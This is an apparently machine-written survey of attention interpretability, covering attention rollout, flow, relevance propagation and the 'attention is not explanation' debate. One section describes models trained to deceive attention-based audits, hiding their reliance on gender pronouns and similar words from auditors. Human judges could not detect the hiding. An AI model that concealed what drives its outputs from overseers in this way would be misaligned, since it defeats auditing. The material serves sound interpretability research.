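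To test this, they trained a one-layer model on film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random sets of alternative weights that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions, then worked backwards to the raw scores that would produce them. Every matrix of raw scores had full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have formed any of these alternatives.

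This shows that randomly chosen alternatives fail, as one would expect of random matrices, but not that every alternative fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that suitable ones are hard to construct, and counting free numbers suggests that many exist. A 128 × 128 matrix of rank 64 has 64 × (256 − 64) = 12,288 free numbers. Keeping the output fixed at every position takes 128 × 64 = 8,192 equations, and at most another 128 numbers have no effect because adding a constant to a row does not change its softmax. At least 3,968 dimensions remain, about half as many as without the rank limit. With d_k = 32 the count becomes negative, which supports the more modest claim that smaller keys make weights more identifiable.

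Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest giving the value vectors as many entries as the longest input has tokens. With 512 entries, the value vectors stayed linearly independent up to about 380 tokens. Neither this change nor smaller keys reduced accuracy on ten classification tasks, and on film reviews the standard model did better with one-entry keys (88.4 per cent) than with 64-entry keys (80.3 per cent). The researchers caution that harder tasks may need larger keys, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

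In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) accept that weights are not unique but want weights that people can read as proportions. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the row sum. It improves on effective attention because, in the running example, it leaves equal weights unchanged and is unaffected by adding a constant to every value. They also claim to prove that efficient attention never contains negative weights, but this is false. With values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) become (0.758, 0.333, −0.092), which sum to one and give the correct output of 1.15 but include a negative weight.

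### Consequences for head scores

Non-identifiability does not make pattern scores inaccurate. Researchers compute a prefix-matching score from attention weights that they read directly from the model rather than infer from the output, and the head's queries and keys determine those weights exactly. A score of 0.70 means that the head put an average of 0.70 of its attention on the targets.

The proof does weaken an argument from a pattern to a particular output. The head would have written 2 without attending to the middle token at all, so it is harder to claim that it wrote 2 because it attended there. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure has the same difficulty, since it multiplies the lengths by the weights the head actually used, and other weights would have given different contributions to the same sum.

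The ambiguity applies to one input at a time. If another input has values 1, 5 and 3, equal weights give 3 and weights of (1/2, 0, 1/2) give 2, so two patterns that produced the same output on the first input now produce different ones. A claim about what a head does across many inputs is therefore more reliable than an explanation of one output. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) studies a related question for simplified networks, namely whether the function a whole network computes determines the matrices behind its attention scores. It gives conditions under which every set of matrices that would compute the same function can be characterised, and typical parameters meet them.

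The ordinary attention weights are the right ones to average when the claim is about where a head attends. Effective attention is a poor substitute because it can assign weight to a token that had almost no ordinary weight. A norm-weighted score is better when the claim is about which tokens supply the head's output, with directional shares used to check for cancellation.

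## Combining attention across layers with rollout and flow

The scores described so far measure which position a head attends to. In the first layer, this also identifies the word the head reads, because each position still holds only its own token. In later layers, a position also holds information that earlier heads have copied into it, so a head that attends to the position of "cat" may be reading information about another word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, examined a six-layer model whose attention weights above the third layer were nearly uniform and gave little indication of which words mattered. They proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing the weights back to the input.

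### Rollout

Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another.

1. Average the attention patterns of all heads in layer l, giving one matrix A_l.
2. Account for the residual connection by computing Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere).
3. Multiply the layers together: R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1.

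Rollout adds the identity matrix I to the attention matrix A because an attention layer adds its output to its input. If V holds the vectors entering the layer, the vectors leaving it are V + AV = (A + I)V. Halving A + I makes each of its rows sum to one again. The entry R(i,j) is the share of position i's final vector that rollout attributes to input token j.

Take "The cat sat" in an invented two-layer model with causal attention. The table gives the head-averaged weights on the three tokens, in order.

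| Layer and query | Raw weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "The" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, "cat" | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| Layer 1, "sat" | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 |
| Layer 2, "sat" | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0.40, 0.60 |

In layer 2, "sat" puts no attention on "The", but two paths still lead from "sat" to "The", one through the position of "cat" (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16) and one through the position of "sat" (0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09). Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, so "The" gets 0.25.

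### Flow

Flow treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that could flow between it and the output position without exceeding any capacity. A path can carry no more than its narrowest edge, so the path through "cat" carries min(0.40, 0.40) = 0.40 and the path through "sat" carries min(0.60, 0.15) = 0.15. With two layers, the paths to a given token share no edges, so their flows add up, and the score for "The" is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. In deeper models the paths share edges, and finding the largest total requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

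| Score from "sat" in layer 2 | The | cat | sat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Flow | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

Rollout ranks "cat" slightly above "The", and flow reverses the order. Flow computes each token's score separately, so it counts the full 0.40 that can pass through the position of "cat" toward both tokens. Its scores are therefore not shares of a whole. They also tend to be more even than rollout's, which makes flow better at picking out a set of important tokens than at ranking them.

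Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation needed grows with the square of the text's length for rollout and with its fourth power for flow. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

### The original evaluation

Abnar and Zuidema trained their model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model had eight heads per layer and no causal mask, and it was right 96 per cent of the time.

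They compared the attention scores of the classification token with two other measures of importance. Blank-out replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word's embedding. The table gives mean rank correlations over 2,000 test sentences.

| Compared with | Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
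|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Blank-out | 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Blank-out | 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gradient | 3 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow clearly improve on raw attention in the upper layers. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still corresponds to its own word, correlates with blank-out scores almost as well as rollout does in the last layer. Rollout and flow score low in the first layer because they average the attention matrix with the identity matrix. This halves the classification token's weights on all other tokens without changing their order, so it can only have lowered the correlation by moving the classification token itself up the ranking.

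The result did not hold for a larger model. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These are averages over 100 sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so each has a standard error of about 0.02, and even the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

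### Flow and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) give a theoretical argument for flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the payoff on joining the others, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Dividing the payoff this way is the only method that meets certain fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds anything. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the tokens of one layer as players and the total flow as the payoff. They argue that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, so each token's flow is its Shapley value. They also claim that raw attention and rollout cannot be Shapley values.

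Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. This happens in the worked example, where "The" adds 0.55 to the flow if it joins first, but only 0.15 if "cat" has already joined, because "cat" can fill the shared edge by itself. Averaging over all six orders gives Shapley values of 0.275 for "The", 0.225 for "cat" and 0.50 for "sat", which are not the flow scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do specify that the flow is computed only once for the whole graph, but then the total can be divided among the tokens in more than one way, since "The" could receive anything from 0 to 0.55 without changing it.

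Metzger and colleagues repair the theorem by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows. They admit this makes the result trivial. The same definition would turn any list of scores, including rollout's, into Shapley values, so the theorem is no reason to prefer flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the payoff does not measure whether the prediction is correct. They think it reflects the model's confidence, but the total flow from a single output position is always one, because every row of attention weights sums to one.

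### Objections to both methods

Averaging the heads discards information about what each one does. If one head attends only to "The" and another only to "cat", the average is the same as for two heads that each divide their attention equally between the two words. Averaging also gives an inactive head as much influence as an active one.

The formula uses 0.5 on the assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) cites later measurements showing that BERT's positions mostly keep their own content. The error compounds with depth. After 12 layers, the direct path from a token to its own position retains 0.02 per cent of the total (0.5¹²) under rollout's assumption, but 7 per cent (0.8¹²) if each layer keeps 80 per cent.

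Rollout also compounds attention sinks across layers. If every later position puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token in every layer, Â gives that token a weight of 0.40. In a causal model the first token attends only to itself, so any attribution that reaches it stays there, and after 12 layers rollout attributes 1 − 0.6¹² = 99.8 per cent of the output to it. Rollout ignores value vectors, so the result is the same even if the first token's are short.

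The causal mask favours early tokens even without sinks. Abnar and Zuidema therefore advise normalising by the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either method to a GPT-style model. Metzger and colleagues extend flow to such models and divide by a correction for position, but the divisor they print simplifies to the same number for every input token, so it can't remove this bias. With equal capacities and at least two layers, the flow from a token is proportional to the number of positions from that token to the output position, inclusive, so dividing by that number would remove the bias.

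Neither method accounts for the feed-forward networks. Both also ignore the sign of a contribution, so evidence for an answer counts the same as evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) add in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same result for every possible answer, so it can't separate the reasons for "cat" from the reasons for "dog" in a picture of both.

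### Adding gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues keep the multiplication of layers but replace the averaged attention:

Ā_l = I + mean over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺

Here ∇A_l is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. R_l is the relevance of each weight, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with one unit of relevance at the chosen class and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The result depends on the class because the gradient and the relevance do, and heads that don't affect the class's score contribute little to it.

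They tested the method on ViT, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. They masked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also checked how well the maps overlapped with the outlines of labelled objects.

| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (%) |
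|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Rollout does much better than raw attention, but the new score, computed from the last layer alone, beats full rollout on two of the three measures. Weighting attention by its relevance to the answer therefore seems to matter at least as much as tracing it through the layers.

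### Norm-based successors

Another group of methods replaces the attention weights with the size of each token's contribution within a layer, as in the norm weighting of the last section, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does. Modarressi and colleagues added components to the calculation one at a time, using BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks. They report the rank correlation between the resulting scores and a saliency score, the gradient multiplied by the input embedding.

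| What rollout multiplies | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed 0.5 residual (original rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed 0.5 residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
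| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Multiplying across layers helps, as GlobEnc's contributions from the last layer alone reach only 0.41 on sentiment. But including more of the model does not always improve the result, as the collapse with one normalisation shows. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have opposing extreme weights and suspect that these partly cancel. GlobEnc still omits the direct effect of the feed-forward network, because the network's nonlinearity makes that effect hard to divide among tokens.

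Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argue that length is the wrong measure because it ignores direction and gives too much influence to a few very large vector entries. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each token's vector t_ij comes to the attention block's output y_i:

c(i,j) ∝ max(0, |y_i|₁ − |y_i − t_ij|₁)

where |·|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the last section's example, where two long vectors cancelled and a short one made up the whole output, ALTI gives all the credit to the short one.

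The evaluation measured how much the predicted probability fell when words were deleted. Comprehensiveness is the average fall after removing the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the average fall when only those words remain. These are the results for BERT on short and long film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, short / long (higher is better) | Sufficiency, short / long (lower is better) |
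|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.090 | 0.270 / 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.207 | 0.125 / 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.214 | 0.084 / 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.308 | 0.044 / 0.031 |

GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients, but here it does worse than integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. High agreement with one gradient score therefore doesn't guarantee success when words are removed. Ferrando and colleagues also found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so its importance in GlobEnc may come from measuring by length. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends ALTI to translation models. ALTI stops before the final classifier, so, like rollout, it cannot give separate explanations for different answers.

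### Relevance through the whole model

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early uses of relevance propagation in transformers skipped the feed-forward networks. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues (2024) propagate relevance through the whole model, including the softmax. This captures a word's effect on where a head attends, which rollout misses because it takes the attention weights as given. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the model's internal vectors. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful results than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

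### Rollout in recent comparisons

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists rollout and relevance propagation as the two standard attribution methods for transformers, but rollout now serves mostly as a baseline. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of an image one by one, once in ascending and once in descending order of importance, and takes the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves as the score. On ImageNet, rollout scores 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On pictures containing objects of two classes, where the explanation has to pick out one of them, the scores are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.46. Rollout falls much further behind on these pictures, as Chefer and colleagues' objection predicts.

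The gap is smaller in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which compares eight methods on models that answer questions about images. For correctly answered questions from the MMStar benchmark, rollout ranks between third and sixth on four measures, and AttnLRP beats it on three of them.

Rollout can also outperform other methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests it on a small vision transformer by deleting the image regions that rollout marks as important. Rollout scores 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.49 for the gradient-based method Grad-CAM and 0.48 for deleting regions in random order. On a second inspection dataset, however, rollout does worse than RISE, which masks random parts of the image and doesn't need the attention weights.

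Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) finds that rollout's maps change little when the input does, but only because they are nearly flat. The same benchmark and *HiLRP* (2026) both report that faithfulness correlation, a common measure, barely distinguishes between methods on modern vision transformers. *HiLRP* attributes this to the models tolerating the removal of even important regions.

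### Why neither method can label a head

Rollout and flow estimate which input words contribute to a position's final vector, and averaging over heads removes the information needed to label one. Abnar and Zuidema also give a version for single heads, which multiplies one head's pattern by the rollout of the layers below. Suppose a head in layer 2 of the worked example puts all its attention on the previous token. Its row for "sat" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying by Â_1 gives (0.40, 0.60, 0). A perfect previous-token head now appears to split its attention between two words, because the position it attends to already contains some information from "The".

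Rollout also misrepresents induction heads. An induction head finds its target position using information about the preceding token, which an earlier head has copied there. Rollout counts that preceding token as something the induction head reads and passes on, although the token's role was to direct the head's attention.

The head's own attention pattern on diagnostic inputs is therefore the right evidence for a label. The single-head version of rollout is useful afterwards for estimating which words had reached the positions the head attends to. AttnLRP or Chefer and colleagues' method is better than rollout for finding out which words led a model to a particular answer, and deleting the highest-scoring words is a way to check the result.

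## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often use raw attention weights, like rollout and relevance propagation, to show which words led a model to a prediction. Highlighting the words with the largest weights was already common in 2019, when several groups tested whether those words were the ones that mattered. They disagreed about the results and about what an explanation has to do. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A highlighted word can look like an obvious reason for a prediction even when the model based the prediction on something else.

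Most of the tests used a much simpler network than a transformer. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a state h_t for each word, which also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer gives each state a weight α_t, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no decision, leaving out constant terms, the predicted probability is

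ŷ = σ(Σ_t α_t z_t), with z_t = θ · h_t

where θ is a learned vector and σ turns any number into a probability. Each text has one set of weights, and only the output layer lies between them and the prediction.

### Correlations and substitute weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained BiLSTM models to classify texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, answer questions, and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

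The first test compared the ranking of each text's words by attention weight with their rankings by two other measures. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word while the attention weights stay fixed. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.40 means that they agree on 70 per cent of pairs. For the classification tasks, the table gives the results for one of the two classes.

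| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

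The last column comes from models in which each state depends only on its own word. Part of the agreement is automatic, because without mixing between words, the gradient for a word contains its attention weight as a factor. But attention also agreed better with leave-one-out in these models, by about 0.375 on average, so the BiLSTM's mixing between words seems to be the main problem.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ includes the many irrelevant words in a text, whose ranking is mostly noise. They argue that this noise should have affected the other measures too, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Attention may still agree with both measures on the few most important words, which τ does not measure separately.

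In the second test they kept the states and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights 100 times often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for substitute weights α̃ that

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. The search came close to 0.69 for many texts. The model assigned one review a 0.01 probability of being positive and attended strongly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave almost the same probability.

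The formula for ŷ shows how this can happen. If the BiLSTM has spread the evidence over all the states, so that three words have z values of −4.4, −4.6 and −5.0, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.012. If only "waste" carries evidence, with a z of −10 against 0 for the other words, a weight of 0.46 on it gives a probability of 0.01, and moving that weight to "was" raises it to 0.50. Jain and Wallace found something like the second case in patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction. They suggest that a few words in those patients' summaries are decisive.

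The limit of 0.01 is also much looser for confident predictions. When the probability starts at 0.01, the sum inside σ can rise by 0.7 or fall by any amount without moving the probability by more than 0.01. When it starts at 0.50, the sum can change by only 0.04 in either direction. The search therefore succeeded partly because the models' predictions were confident.

### Removing the most-attended states

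Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard, asking only whether the weights rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, whatever information those states hold. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their four datasets contained product, restaurant and film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten classes each. Their main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested the sentence-level weights.

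Removing the most-attended sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. Depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of documents. In another 8 to 12 per cent, removing the most-attended sentence changed it but removing the random one did not. One might have expected a larger effect, since the documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same answer.

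They allowed for such redundancy by removing states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. A likely reason is that attention weights are never negative. A state that favours a different class can therefore have a large weight, even though removing it only strengthens the decision. Its gradient would be negative.

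The encoder also mattered. When the model attended to all the words of a document through a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the words to change the decision. They had to remove far fewer with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, though ranking them by the product of the two often worked better still.

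### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but object to the substitute weights, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text and no trained model had produced them. An average IMDB review has 179 weights and the prediction is a single number, so it is hardly surprising that other weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that keep the weights tied to a model.

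They first trained BiLSTM models with the attention weights fixed at equal values. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Because the difference was so small, they dropped both datasets from the later tests. If a model performs almost as well without learned attention weights, testing it can't show much about whether such weights explain predictions.

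They then retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights were fairly stable on the short film reviews but varied widely on texts without evidence of diabetes, which makes the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less remarkable.

The third test moves the weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores.

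| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
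| Word-by-word network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than weights it had learned for itself, so they are far from arbitrary.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model to match the first model's predictions while attending differently, with the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

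Here a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's. For the same change in attention, these adversaries changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's substitute weights did. Still, on IMDB one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's method suggested.

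They also treat the poor scores in the last row as evidence that adversarial weights are worse explanations, but the IMDB result permits another reading. The same adversary scored 0.905 with its own BiLSTM, whereas the word-by-word network scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights, less than it did with equal weights. The BiLSTM had presumably moved information to positions whose own words were uninformative. Highlighting those words would misrepresent how an accurate model reached its predictions, which is what Jain and Wallace feared. The test measures whether the weights mark informative words, but a model can put weight on informative words without relying on them.

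### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to attend as little as possible to words that they needed. They added a penalty to the training loss,

R = −λ log(1 − Σ_{t in I} α_t)

where I is the set of words to hide. The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

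Unlike the earlier studies, this one included a transformer, BERT. Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention from its classification token, whose final vector determines the prediction. They also blocked attention between the hidden words and the rest of the text, so that information from the hidden words could not reach the classification token through other words. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the hidden words' share of the classification token's attention, averaged over heads, both as percentages.

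| Task and hidden words | Words deleted | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon: gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 (13.9) | 97.2 (0.01) |
| Gender of a person in a biography: pronouns | 72.8 | 100 (80.8) | 99.9 (under 0.001) |
| Sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added: the review | 50.4 | 90.8 (59.0) | 90.9 (under 0.01) |
| Admission from reference letters: rank and percentile | 68.2 | 74.7 (2.6) | 76.2 (under 0.1) |

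The sentiment result is especially clear, because a model that ignored the review could only guess. Checking every head separately would not help an auditor either. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised the head that attended most to the hidden words, its attention to them also fell almost to zero, and accuracy hardly changed.

They traced how two simpler models did this. The BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring states before the attention layer, and it still identified gender correctly in over 99 per cent of biographies after they set the weights on the pronouns to zero. The other model attends directly to word embeddings, so it could not move information between words. Instead, it made the pronouns' vectors longer to offset their small weights. Norm-weighted attention would help to reveal the longer vectors, but not the information that the BiLSTM had moved.

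Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced the BiLSTM's choice between physician and surgeon. They said yes for 66 per cent of predictions with the ordinary model and for none with the manipulated one. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 for ordinary attention. Nobody measured how many individual predictions depended on gender, so the 66 per cent may be wrong too. The study does show that people can't detect the manipulation from the highlights.

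Hiding attention reduced performance more in translation. On English-to-German image captions, reducing the attention to the corresponding source words from 20.6 to 1.1 per cent lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 20.6. With equal attention weights, the score was 18.5.

These results show that low attention to a word doesn't prove the model ignored it. This matters most for audits, where a developer may have a reason to mislead. The results don't show that ordinary training produces misleading attention weights, since no ordinary loss rewards a model for giving particular words low attention.

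### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction among others. Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "boring", and either word would be enough for a negative verdict. An explanation that cites only "waste" is incomplete but not false. Finding other weights that give the same prediction therefore doesn't refute the explanation given by the weights the model used. They add that more than one explanation can be plausible, and that testing plausibility requires human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not consult. They agree that the ease of finding alternatives is a serious problem if the explanation is meant to be faithful, that is, to describe what caused the prediction.

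This is a better reply to the argument from substitute weights than to Serrano and Smith. Redundant evidence can explain why removing one state leaves the decision unchanged, but not why ranking the states another way so often gives a smaller set whose removal changes the decision.

Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions that the studies left unstated. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify three:

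- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rely mainly on this assumption.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace rely on this one when they look for different explanations of the same decision.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Tests that delete words, and heat maps in general, need this assumption.

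All three assumptions can fail. Two models can reach the same answer by different methods, and "not" and "good" do not contribute independently to the meaning of "not good". Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions so that researchers can discuss their merits, but leave that discussion to later work.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human ratings or correct labels, because both measure what people think the model ought to use. By that rule, the word-by-word network provides weak evidence of faithfulness, since Wiegreffe and Pinter judge it by how well it predicts the correct labels. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the explanation shows the model's real reasons.

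They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than asking whether it is faithful at all. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail in some cases, so counterexamples can always be found. Jain and Wallace's results fit this approach, because the same method on the same dataset gave sensible results for diabetic patients and poor ones for the others.

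### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction should use attention. Saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and deletion, are designed for this. They cover the whole computation from word embeddings to output, while an attention weight describes one step of it. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Researchers have also judged attention by its agreement with gradients, which suggests using the gradients directly.

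This is the most useful practical advice from the dispute, but saliency methods also have weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova note that deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the input is strange. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites work by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation among a range of saliency methods. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement with another method is not a valid test, since it assumes that the other method is nearly right. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first experiment but does not affect Serrano and Smith's removal experiments.

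The task matters too. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random attention weights barely affect text classification, while equal weights greatly damage translation. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute and argues that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The 2024 paper itself finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Even in translation, where attention matters more, Bastings and Filippova report that saliency methods align words better than attention does.

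### From recurrent networks to transformer heads

The effect of mixing applies most directly to transformers. Attention was a better guide to importance when each state held information only about its own word, which in a transformer is true only in the first layer. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's finding that raw attention tracked the effect of blanking out words in the first layer but not in the third. The argument from substitute weights also applies, since many sets of attention weights can give the same head output on a long input.

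A single weight is also much further from the prediction in a transformer. It scales one term in one head's output, and the residual stream and later layers provide many other routes to the answer. A transformer can't do without attention altogether, as the news classifiers could, because nothing else in it moves information between positions. Individual heads can still be dispensable. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test can easily be adapted to check a head, by replacing its pattern with equal weights over the permitted positions and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

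A pattern score can still accurately describe where a head attends. Bastings and Filippova say that studying the role of attention heads remains a legitimate aim. Kadem and Zheng credit the dispute with moving transformer research from visualising attention to ablating heads, with attention patterns used to suggest hypotheses.

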